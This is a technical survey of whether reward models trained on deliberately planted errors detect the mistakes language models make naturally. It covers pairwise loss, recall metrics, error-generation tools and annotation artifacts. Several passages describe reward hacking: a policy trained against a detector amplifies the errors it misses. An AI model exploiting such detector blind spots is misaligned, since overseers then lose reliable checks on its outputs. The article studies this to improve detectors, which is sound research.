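# Do reward models trained on synthetic errors catch the errors policies make?

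## Reward models, policies and planted errors

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores another model's outputs. Developers of large language models use the scores to decide which outputs to keep as training data, which to return to a user and which to reinforce. A reward model needs bad outputs to learn from, and one cheap way to get them is to insert errors into correct solutions, programs or summaries. Whoever inserts an error knows where it is, so no one has to label it separately. Whether a reward model trained on these planted errors also catches the mistakes that language models make on their own is a separate question.

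Long multiplication shows the difference on a small scale. To find 1234 × 5678, one multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5 in turn, shifts each product into place and adds. The first addition is 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, and the final answer is 7,006,652. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses this solution to show how a program can plant an error. In the leftmost column of the first addition, the digits and the carry sum to 9. The program treats the 9 as a 10 and carries an extra one, which changes the line to 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252. Carrying this wrong sum through the remaining steps gives 7,016,652.

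In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, compute 62 × 79 by the same method, and it made a mistake that nobody had planted. The model got both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but wrote their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. Here too a column sums to 9, and the carry rule would have produced 4,908, but the model wrote a 5 in place of the 9. Another rule in Wu and colleagues' program, which swaps a single digit at random, could have produced 4,858. This solution and the one with the planted carry error each contain one wrong line of addition, but the two lines went wrong in different ways.

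### Policies, reward models and detectors

The policy is the model that developers train to write better responses. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y), which developers use to train the policy or to choose among its outputs. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) defines the term broadly enough to include a simple program that compares a final answer with an answer key, but most writers use it only for trained models. A detector is any model that judges whether an output, or part of it, contains an error. This includes reward models that penalize errors and models that write review comments on code, even if nobody turns the comments into a score.

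Some reward models score a whole response at once, while a process reward model scores each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) formally defines the output for a solution with steps y₁ to y_T as the probability that step y_t is correct, given the problem and all the steps up to that point. The training label is the position of the earliest wrong step, or T + 1 if no step is wrong. In the damaged multiplication the label is 5, since four products precede the bad addition. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that labels stop at the earliest error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. For example, the next line of the damaged solution, 106,252 + 740,400 = 846,652, adds correctly but uses a wrong number.

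Other researchers define a process reward model as an estimate of the chance that a partial solution will still end in the right answer. Its scores can differ from those of a model that judges whether each step is correct. If the policy makes a slip that it usually repairs two lines later, the step is incorrect, but the partial solution may still have a good chance of success. Planted errors provide labels for whether a step is correct.

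### The pairwise loss

Reward models for whole responses commonly learn from pairs. Each example holds a prompt x, a better response y_good and a worse one y_bad. In ordinary training from human feedback a labeler picks the better response. With planted errors the intact original serves as y_good and the damaged copy as y_bad, and no labeler has to choose. Training then minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y_good) − r(x, y_bad)),

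where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, σ of the score gap is the probability that a judge prefers y_good. The loss therefore rewards the model for scoring the better response above the worse one, and by a clear margin. With equal scores the loss is about 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction brings it down to 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 2.13.

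The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so it does not set a score below which a response is wrong. A developer who wants a yes-or-no detector has to choose that threshold separately. The loss also doesn't indicate why y_good is better. If the damaged copies happen to be slightly longer than the originals, a model can lower its loss by giving shorter responses higher scores, without checking the arithmetic.

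### Three uses of a score

The simplest use is filtering. Developers sample many responses from the policy, throw away those with low scores and fine-tune the policy on the rest. If the detector accepts a wrong response (a missed error), that response becomes one bad example in the training data.

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) trained a process reward model on planted logical errors and used it to pick the best of eight solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. The average result on seven reasoning benchmarks was 0.591, compared with 0.528 when the base model was the selector. Because the policy does not change, all of that gain comes from better selection. Researchers have often judged process reward models in this way,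 but Zheng and colleagues object that the outcome depends heavily on the model that writes the candidates and reveals little about which errors the reward model can find.

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the policy. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, the policy generates a group of responses to a prompt, and training makes each response more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, note that this amplifies whatever the checker accepts, right or wrong. A missed error can therefore become more common from one round to the next. At the extreme, this is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward in ways that do not serve the goal.

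### Counting what a detector catches

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 solutions, 200 of which contain an error, and a detector judges every solution. The counts below are invented.

| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution contains an error | 160 caught | 40 missed errors | 200 |
| Solution is correct | 80 false alarms | 720 accepted correctly | 800 |

Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, here 160 of 240, or 67%. A false alarm is a correct output that the detector flags.

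Precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and rejects 10% of correct solutions. On a test set of 500 intact and 500 damaged solutions, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 50, for a precision of 89%. On solutions from a strong policy that errs 5% of the time, its precision is 30%. Test sets with planted errors are often evenly split between intact and damaged solutions, so their precision figures are of little use for predicting performance in deployment unless the false alarm rate is also reported.

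Research on bug detection and research on rewards use "false positive" in opposite senses. In bug detection, "positive" means buggy. *Improving IR-based Bug Localization with Semantics-Driven Query Reduction* (2025) defines precision and recall on that basis, and in the bug-report filtering task of *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), a false positive is a false alarm that a tool labels as a real bug. In research on rewards, "positive" means rewarded, and Gupta and Joshi call it a false positive when a checker rewards an incorrect response. The 40 missed errors in the table are false negatives in the bug-detection sense and false positives in the reward sense.

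Recall and precision can change meaning along with it. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, but recall there is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. In the table's terms, these checkers raise false alarms on an average of 7 to 14% of correct answers, and very few of the answers they accept are wrong. "F1" usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.73 for the table. Zheng and colleagues instead use it for the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones, which would be 0.85 for the same counts if the detector also located every error it caught.

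### Why researchers plant errors

The main alternative is to have people read model outputs and mark the mistakes, which is slow. For ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 math solutions written by twelve language models, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level training and gave them the reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined when the three disagreed. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed less than half the time on wrong solutions from the hardest problem set. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human step labels as high-fidelity but expensive and limited in scale.

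Planting errors avoids most of this because the location and type of each error are known in advance. In *GPRM* (November 2026), a process reward model, a teacher model inserts an arithmetic mistake, an invalid inference or a contradiction of an earlier conclusion into a chosen step of a mathematical solution. Developers can request as many errors of each type as they like, including types that a policy makes too rarely to collect. *Tricky²* (2026) adds bugs written by GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to a collection of faulty human programs. The paper acknowledges that bugs that models make naturally would be more realistic, but treats collecting them at scale as infeasible.

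Planted errors also give people who rate critiques something definite to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code, and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written. Many unmodified answers contain no serious bug, and when one does, the rater may not notice that a critique missed it. Raters agreed with one another less on critiques of unmodified code than on critiques of code with planted bugs, and critics trained on the ratings of unmodified code performed worse.

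But the procedure for planting errors can produce wrong labels. A changed step may still be true. Chi and Wang deal with this by working in formal logic, where for most error types a prover tests whether the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. If it does, they discard the example. The unaltered solution in the pair can also contain an error. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. A developer who assumes that a correct answer means every step is correct, and then plants an error in step 6, may label a real error in step 3 as correct.

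### Three populations of errors

Whoever plants the errors chooses the mix of error types. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors in open-ended reasoning, and any list of rules may also miss some.

Natural errors, which a model or person makes without being asked to, have their own patterns. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had language models add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and give only the answer. Two kinds of error, shifting one number sideways and mishandling a carry where a column sums to 9 or 10, explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The program of Wu and colleagues plants exactly this carry error, so its rule is realistic for some models, though it may be less so for others. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's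 multiplication errors. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, against about 44% by chance. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B did not show this pattern.

It therefore matters which models made the natural errors in a test. On-policy errors are those made by the policy the detector is meant to judge, and a detector may do badly on them even if it does well on the natural errors of a dozen other models. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose recall, in the sense used here, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger. Collections of natural errors also omit the errors that nobody noticed. McAleese and colleagues found that people spotted the natural bugs in their data more easily than the planted ones, and pointed out that a person had already caught every natural bug.

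The remaining population is the errors that survive optimization against the detector. If training removes nine tenths of the errors in the table that the detector catches and none of those it misses, the policy now makes 16 errors that the detector catches and 40 that it misses. Recall drops from 80% to 29%, although the detector has not changed and the policy has improved. If the policy also learns to make the missed errors more often, recall drops further. Gupta and Joshi call a missed error exploitable when it depends on a feature of the response that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. They add that almost every published error rate for a checker comes from a fixed set of outputs, whereas the outputs keep changing during training.

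Let R(D; Q) be the recall of a detector D on wrong responses from a source Q. Anyone who trains D on planted errors can measure R(D; planted) with almost no effort. A developer who wants to improve a policy needs to know R(D; π₀), where π₀ is the policy before training, and R(D; π₁), where π₁ is the same policy after training against D. The question is whether a high R(D; planted) comes with high values of the other two, at a false-alarm rate low enough to be useful, and whether the answer depends on how the errors were planted.

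Some experiments measure detection, which is R itself. Others measure selection, as in Chi and Wang's best-of-eight test, or self-correction, as in the multiplication experiment of Wu and colleagues, where a model had to find and correct a wrong step in its own working. Only reinforcement learning against the detector produces π₁, and most of the evidence comes from detectors that nobody has used to train a policy.

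## How planted errors are made and how they differ from natural ones

A detector's recall on planted errors depends on how they were planted. Methods range from random swaps to bugs that a working programmer could have written. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) applied six methods to a news summary about a short-eared owl that was found emaciated in Flintshire and is recovering. Swapping one place name moved the owl to Bettisfield, which the article also mentions. Using a language model to fill in blanks produced a summary in which the owl was "found dead" in London and is recovering. The least artificial method used a summary that a model had written by itself, which described an injured golden owl in a former coal mine in Lancashire. Cao and Wang used the faulty summaries to train summarizers, but a detector could learn from the same data.

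### Fixed rules

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) wrote four rules for making true sentences false, which they used for a detector called FactCC in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. Several later teams reused the rules. A program picks a sentence from a news article, so the sentence starts out consistent with the article, and then applies one of the rules to it. The articles need no labels.

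| Rule | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number swap | the $12.6 million lien | the $3.45 million lien |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |

The replacement names and numbers come from the same article. Two further operations leave the label unchanged. One paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. The other randomly repeats or deletes words, because model-written summaries contain such glitches. Each example consists of a sentence, its label and the position of the change. Kryściński and colleagues generated 1,003,355 examples this way, 50.2% of them labeled inconsistent.

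Some of these labels can be wrong. If the article uses two names for the same company, swapping one for the other leaves the sentence true. Noise can delete the word "not", which reverses the meaning while the label stays the same. Some developers damage reference summaries instead of article sentences, but the reference may already be false. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, cite an estimate that 75% of the reference summaries in XSum are noisy or not factual. XSum is a dataset of BBC articles that uses each article's first sentence as its summary.

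Kryściński and colleagues chose their rules for planting errors after studying real summaries, where wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common errors. Even so, most of FactCC's misjudgments involved commonsense mistakes by the summarizers, which people spot easily but which are hard to produce with a rule.

### Errors from a model's weaker outputs

A language model can generate errors without hand-written rules. Goyal and Durrett had a model paraphrase a reference summary and took its tenth-best version, assuming that lower-ranked versions are more likely to contain mistakes. They labeled new information in that version as unsupported. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing and Language Model Infilling* (2022), Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues blanked out a subject, object or relation in a summary. They then had a model read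 the article and propose ways to fill the blank, and used the proposals ranked 5 to 15.

A low rank does not guarantee an error. When Balachandran and colleagues checked 500 of their examples by hand, over 90% were false. They generated about 1.23 million damaged summaries for one dataset, so if even 5% were mislabeled, about 60,000 would have the wrong label.

Cao and Wang's last method uses summaries that a model wrote as usual, without editing them. They kept a summary as a bad example if the model had given a low probability to the first word of a name or number. In one summary, the model gave a probability of 0.10 to "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", the footballer Wayne Rooney's first name, which was correct although it wasn't in the article. The errors collected this way are natural, but the labels are guesses, so Cao and Wang had to tune the probability threshold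 against summaries that people had annotated.

### Generators learned from real mistakes

When programmers fix a bug, they leave a record of the mistake. Reversing the fix restores the buggy code, and a program can learn from such fixes to plant similar bugs in other code. Jibesh Patra and Michael Pradel presented a tool that does this, SemSeed, at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021). It takes a set of past fixes and a program in which to plant bugs.

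Suppose that a past fix changed `process.platform !== 'win32'` to `process.platform === 'darwin'`. SemSeed replaces the names and values with placeholders, which gives a general pattern for a wrong comparison with a wrong value. It then looks for code that fits the pattern and whose names have similar meanings, as measured by embeddings, which represent words as vectors. The expression `process.arch === 'x64'` qualifies because it also checks a property of the computer, whereas `item.errCode === -1` has the right form but an unrelated meaning. To choose the wrong value, SemSeed solves an analogy: what is to 'x64' as 'win32' is to 'darwin'? It computes

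emb('x64') + emb('win32') − emb('darwin'),

where emb gives a word's vector, averages the result with similar analogies for the other names, and picks a nearby word. The planted bug is `process.arch !== 'x86'`.

Patra and Pradel built SemSeed, which plants bugs using patterns learned from 2,880 fixes in popular JavaScript projects. They tested whether it could recreate the bugs behind 720 later fixes. It could have recreated at most 53, because the others followed a new pattern or needed a word outside its list. It recreated 47, and a version that ignored meaning recreated 16. Patra and Pradel also retrained DeepBugs, an existing bug detector, on SemSeed's bugs instead of random substitutions. At one threshold, the share of real bugs it found rose from 7% to 53%, with roughly the same precision, though it trained on about a seventh as many planted bugs.

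SemSeed's labels are reliable only if a commit whose message contains a word like "fix" really fixed a bug, and if the reversed change also breaks the new code it is applied to. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) points out that learning directly from real bugs would avoid losing information in an intermediate step. It also questions whether BugLab, which trains a bug generator alongside a detector without any real bugs, produces realistic bugs.

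Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, used a program to check the labels. Their method, BIFI, needs a critic that can tell good code from bad. For Python syntax they used the language's own parser, which accepted about 3 million snippets from GitHub and rejected 38,000. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Randomly drop, insert or replace one to three tokens in good snippets, and train a "fixer" to undo the damage.
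2. Run the fixer on real bad snippets and keep the repairs that the parser accepts.
3. Train a "breaker" on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to turn good code into realistically bad code.
4. Run the breaker on good snippets and keep the results that the parser rejects.
5. Retrain the fixer on the pairs from steps 2 and 4, and repeat from step 2.

After two rounds, the fixer repaired 90.5% of 15,000 real bad snippets that it had not seen, up from 62.0%. Further training on randomly damaged code alone reached at most 63.3%. These figures measure only repair, because the parser had already detected every error. When Yasunaga and Liang removed the parser's checks from the loop, accuracy fell to 84.0%. The parser can confirm that a snippet is broken, but not that a repair does what the programmer intended. Most errors in summaries and reasoning have no comparable automatic check.

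Newer generators learn where to put a bug as well as what it should look like. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-9B on reversed bug fixes. The model reads a whole file of correct code and writes a patch that breaks it.

All of these generators learn from mistakes that someone noticed. *PROBE* (2026) sorted bugs in software projects into 33 types and found that maintainers tend to fix visible failures and behavior that contradicts the documentation, while AI coding agents more often report logical bugs with subtly wrong results. A panel of agents judged 85% of the reports valid, so the comparison relies partly on agents' own judgment. If the comparison is right, a generator trained on past fixes will probably plant too few subtle bugs.

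### Asking a model or a person for an error

A simpler method is to tell a language model to insert a mistake into a correct text. The model returns the altered text, sometimes with a note on what changed. Developers of preference reward models use similar instructions to make a response worse in one respect, such as relevance.

*BugPilot* (2025) tested two ways of getting bugs from a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4. When told to introduce a bug, the agent produced bugs that were less varied than real ones and typically far simpler. The researchers also told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and collected the bugs it introduced by accident. These accidental bugs were harder for all three models tested than the deliberate ones, and harder than the bugs in two existing synthetic datasets. Although obtained on demand, they are natural errors of Claude Sonnet 4.

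A change that looks like a bug may have no effect on what a program does. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), researchers used three tools to generate over 1.9 million altered pieces of Java code, and counted about 435,000 of them as bugs. They also showed 97 people a sample of 500 alterations that had passed the projects' tests. The participants found it hardest to tell bugs from harmless changes when the alterations came from BugFarm, a tool designed to fool learned detectors.

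A person can plant an error and check it at the same time, as contractors did with ChatGPT's code for McAleese and colleagues. Researchers prepared 42 faulty solutions for *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) and verified by hand that each contained exactly one intended error. They preferred planted errors because natural ones are hard to control across the study's solution formats. Careful checking makes the labels more reliable, but people can still disagree about what counts as an error. When Goyal and Durrett separately marked errors in 50 summaries, they agreed on the faulty passages 74% of the time.

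Human-written errors don't necessarily resemble a model's either. In *BUMP* (2022), people added a single error to each reference summary with as few changes as possible. Summarization models gave these summaries lower probabilities than the faulty summaries in earlier, model-written test sets, so a policy would seldom write them. They were also harder for automatic metrics to tell from correct summaries, which shows that an error can be hard to detect even when it is unrealistic.

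### How natural errors differ

The mix of error types is the easiest difference to measure. Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of the errors made by BART, a summarization model, on XSum were extrinsic, which means they introduced information absent from the article. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, extrinsic errors were rare, and most errors misreported events, often because the model had compressed or merged sentences. FactCC-style rules match neither pattern, since they take their names and numbers from the article and produce event errors almost only by swapping pronouns. Having a model write the errors does not guarantee a better mix. When *AMRFact* (2023) used GPT-4 Turbo to classify 1,000 summaries from another generator, Falsesum, only five linked two statements incorrectly.

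Planted errors also tend to come one at a time. *OptArgus* (2026) tests detectors on optimization problems that language models have translated from words into mathematics. A single natural output can contain several interacting errors, and some apparent errors are only consequences of an earlier one. For example, a model that misreads a limit on working hours as a limit on workers may then define the wrong variable, write a constraint in the wrong units and report an impossible schedule. Training a detector on isolated edits does not expose it to such groups of errors.

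When a solver makes a natural error, the later steps usually build on it. If a solver writes 50 instead of 40 in step 3, step 4 will normally use 50. If a program instead plants that error in a finished solution by editing only step 3, step 4 still uses 40, and the two steps contradict each other. In arithmetic, a program can avoid this by recomputing the remaining steps, as Wu and colleagues did with their multiplications. Avoiding such contradictions is much harder in an essay or a large codebase.

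Many natural errors are omissions. In one of Goyal and Durrett's examples, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition at a hospital after a trip to the U.S. Virgin Islands. The summary left out the hospital and the trip, so it wrongly placed the boys in critical condition in the islands. Swapping names would not produce this error. Omissions also complicate the labels used to train process reward models, which mark the earliest wrong step, because every line of a proof that leaves out a case may be correct.

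A person or model that makes a natural error usually believes it. A programmer who thinks a price already includes tax will write code that adds no tax, a comment that explains why, and a test that expects the untaxed total. If a generator instead deletes the tax line from correct code, the comment still describes the tax and the test still checks for it. Cao and Wang's owl "found dead" has the same conflict, because whoever wrote the rest of the sentence knew the owl was alive. A detector can catch planted errors like these by looking for a contradiction, but this will not work on an author who is consistently wrong. In *BugPilot*'s accidental bugs, the surrounding code still reflects the mistake, because the agent did not know it was making one.

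Crude edits can also leave awkward text. On a sample of 200 summaries, FactCC's negative examples scored 2.24 for coherence, compared with 3.01 for those of AMRFact, which alters a representation of a sentence's meaning and generates new text from it. Edits to code can look unnatural too. In a loop over `coordinates.length`, DeepBugs' random method replaced `length` with `enableClickBuster`, a name few programmers would put there by mistake. SemSeed used `offsetHeight`, which is more plausible because it also refers to a size.

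Error frequency also varies. About half of FactCC's training examples are inconsistent, but only about 1% of the GitHub snippets in BIFI failed to parse, and 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries contained at least one extrinsic error. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) damaged 30% of their training summaries to match an estimate of the natural rate. Their model corrects summaries and can also serve as a detector. It had a recall of 0.95 on planted errors but changed only 19 of 62 summaries with natural ones, so matching the overall frequency did not make up for the other differences.

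### Type mix and within-type loss

Recall on any collection of errors is a weighted average:

recall = Σₖ (share of type k) × (recall on type k).

The figures below are invented. They describe a detector that is good at catching swapped names and poor at catching invented facts.

| Type of error | Recall | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 0.95 | 80% | 10% |
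| Wrong events | 0.50 | 20% | 30% |
| Invented facts | 0.10 | 0% | 60% |

Recall on the planted errors is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. Recall on the natural errors is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.305. The detector's recall for each error type is the same in both cases, so the whole drop comes from the different mix of types.

The overall repair rate also depends on the mix of errors. The real errors in Yasunaga and Liang's test set were 26.6% unbalanced parentheses, 41.9% indentation errors and 31.5% other invalid syntax. The fixer trained on random damage repaired 87.7%, 39.4% and 70.5% of these, respectively. Weighted by how common each type was, these rates average to 62.0%. Indentation errors were the most common type and the one the fixer repaired least often. Repairing them often takes two matching changes, and random damage rarely produces errors that need this.

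Recall can also be lower on natural errors than on planted errors of the same type. Suppose that on natural errors the three recalls are 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05. Overall recall is then 0.20, not 0.305. Let pₖ and nₖ be the planted and natural shares of type k, and let rₖ and sₖ be the detector's recall on planted and natural errors of that type. The gap splits into two parts:

Σₖ pₖrₖ − Σₖ nₖsₖ = Σₖ (pₖ − nₖ)rₖ + Σₖ nₖ(rₖ − sₖ).

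In the example the total gap is 0.66, of which 0.555 comes from the type mix and 0.105 from lower recall within types.

A developer who knows the natural mix of error types can correct for the first part of the loss, which comes from the difference in mix. Reweighting the test results changes the figure from 0.86 to 0.305, and planting more invented facts for training may raise the recall of 0.10 on that type. The planted set in the example contains no invented facts, so the developer would have to add some to measure that recall. Reweighting cannot repair the loss within a type, because the planted examples that get more weight still differ from natural ones in the same ways.

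How much of the gap counts as within-type loss depends on how finely the error types are divided. In Yasunaga and Liang's data, programmers forgot to close a parenthesis far more often inside another pair than outside one. The fixer trained on random damage repaired 85.8% of the nested cases and 92.5% of the others. The lower repair rate on nested cases is a within-type loss if all unclosed parentheses are one type, but it counts as a difference in mix if nested ones are a separate type, and the developer can address it by planting more of them. That works only if the generator can produce the missing kind of error. A rule that edits finished text will not produce a misunderstanding that runs through the whole solution, however heavily its examples are weighted.

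Wu and colleagues compared their planted multiplication errors with the errors that trained models made, and found that the planted errors covered nearly every kind. In 70% of the solutions checked for Qwen2.5, the program that planted errors had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error the model had made. Despite this overlap, training on the planted errors did not teach the models to correct their own mistakes in the self-correction test.

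## What a model learns from pairs that differ by one edit

A damaged copy usually matches its original in everything except the edit. If two responses differ only in one wrong step, only that step can explain why one is better. In ordinary preference data, the better response may also be longer, more polite or better formatted, and a reward model can learn to reward any of those qualities. Machine learning researchers call examples that differ by one edit "minimal pairs", a term borrowed from linguistics, where it means two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat".

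When two responses differ by only one edit, comparing them doesn't teach a reward model about the features they share, even if those features matter for judging other responses. Edits also usually change more than they are meant to.

### The gradient from one pair

A simple reward model shows both effects. Let r(x, y) = w·f(x, y), where f is a list of features of the response and w gives each feature a weight. For one pair, let d = f(x, y_good) − f(x, y_bad). The pairwise loss is then −log σ(w·d). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so the gradient with respect to w is

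−(1 − σ(w·d)) d.

Each training step moves w in the direction of d. The factor 1 − σ(w·d) shrinks as the model gets better at separating the pair, but it changes only the size of the step.

If a feature has the same value in both responses, its entry in d is zero and the pair does not change its weight. If no edit in the dataset changes the feature, its weight gets no training signal. Developers often add weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so the weight of an untouched feature shrinks toward zero. With a factor of 0.9999, 37% of the starting weight remains after 10,000 steps.

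Suppose each solution has three features, equal to 1 if true and 0 if false: the arithmetic is right, the text reads naturally, and the solution covers every case. A rule creates the damaged copies by changing a number, which also makes a sentence awkward. The originals have features (1, 1, 1) and the copies (0, 0, 1), so d is always (1, 1, 0). If w starts at zero, it stays a multiple of d. The table shows invented results for w = (1.5, 1.5, 0).

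| Better response | Worse response | Score gap | Probability of preferring the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Planted error | 3 | 0.95 |
| Correct, natural wording | Wrong arithmetic, natural wording | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Complete | Missing a case | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correct, awkward wording | Wrong arithmetic, natural wording | 0 | 0.50 |

The reward model has learned nothing about missing cases, and it penalizes awkward wording as heavily as wrong arithmetic. Neither problem would show up on any pair in its training data.

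A yes-or-no detector trained on both copies with separate labels can do worse. Let p_good and p_bad be the detector's estimates of the probability that the intact and damaged copies are correct. For a feature with the same value f_j in both copies, the gradient on its weight is f_j(p_good + p_bad − 1). If the feature raises both estimates so that they add up to more than 1, training reduces its weight, even if the feature would have helped with other errors. The pairwise loss would leave that weight unchanged.

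Gaps in the comparisons matter more once a policy trains on the reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the standard way of fitting a linear reward to comparisons converges, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward for responses with little data, gives better policies under certain assumptions about which responses the comparisons cover.

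### Clues left by the people who write examples

The awkward wording in the example is an artifact, a pattern that happens to predict the label because of how someone made the data. Some of the best-documented artifacts come from natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

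Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without seeing the premises, it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. The classifier could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits. They often wrote contradictions by adding a word like "not", entailments by replacing a word like "dog" with "animal", and neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose. The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample entailment contained the words "animals" and "outdoors".

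Models that saw both sentences also benefited from these clues. Gururangan and colleagues tested three such models, and the best scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

Throwing out the easy examples can create new artifacts. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such clues across the labels instead, since the individual examples are not wrong. A rule or model that plants errors can also leave patterns, and these may be more regular than the patterns left by hundreds of crowd workers.

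### Contrast sets as a test

Minimal edits are also useful for testing. If a classifier relies on a certain word, and an edit changes the correct label without touching that word, the classifier will give both versions the same answer and get one of them wrong. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such edits to test examples from ten datasets. The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. One example describes a photo of two chow dogs face to face, and changing "two" to "three" makes the description false.

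A contrast set consists of the edited versions of one test example. A model is consistent on the set if it gets the original and every edited version right. The table gives results for four of the ten datasets, each with a model that was at or near the state of the art in 2020.

| Task | Original test (%) | Edited examples (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
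| Sentences about two images (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Numerical reading comprehension (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases in a parse (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals. The parser had the lowest consistency. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it modifies "demanded". The parser rarely got both versions of a sentence right, which suggests that it used the words before the phrase to decide what the phrase modified, and largely ignored the phrase itself.

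Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near an example but can't show that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit. They also kept contrast sets out of the training data, since a model could pick up new shortcuts from them.

A test set of originals and copies with planted errors works like a collection of contrast sets. A detector that accepts the originals and rejects the copies can't be relying on topic or anything else they share. It may still miss other kinds of errors. If the generator that planted the errors also made the detector's training data, the detector may be recognizing patterns specific to that generator.

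### Training on counterfactual edits

Other researchers have trained models on minimal edits, a practice called counterfactual augmentation. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of movie reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8.

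A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on other originals but 51.0%, about chance, on edited reviews. When trained on both the originals and their edited versions, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews. The first classifier had learned to treat "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the combined data each word appeared about equally often with both labels and no longer predicted either.

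The benefit also extended to other kinds of text. BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 3.6 to 5.1 points higher on text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp when half of its training reviews were edited versions than when all were originals.

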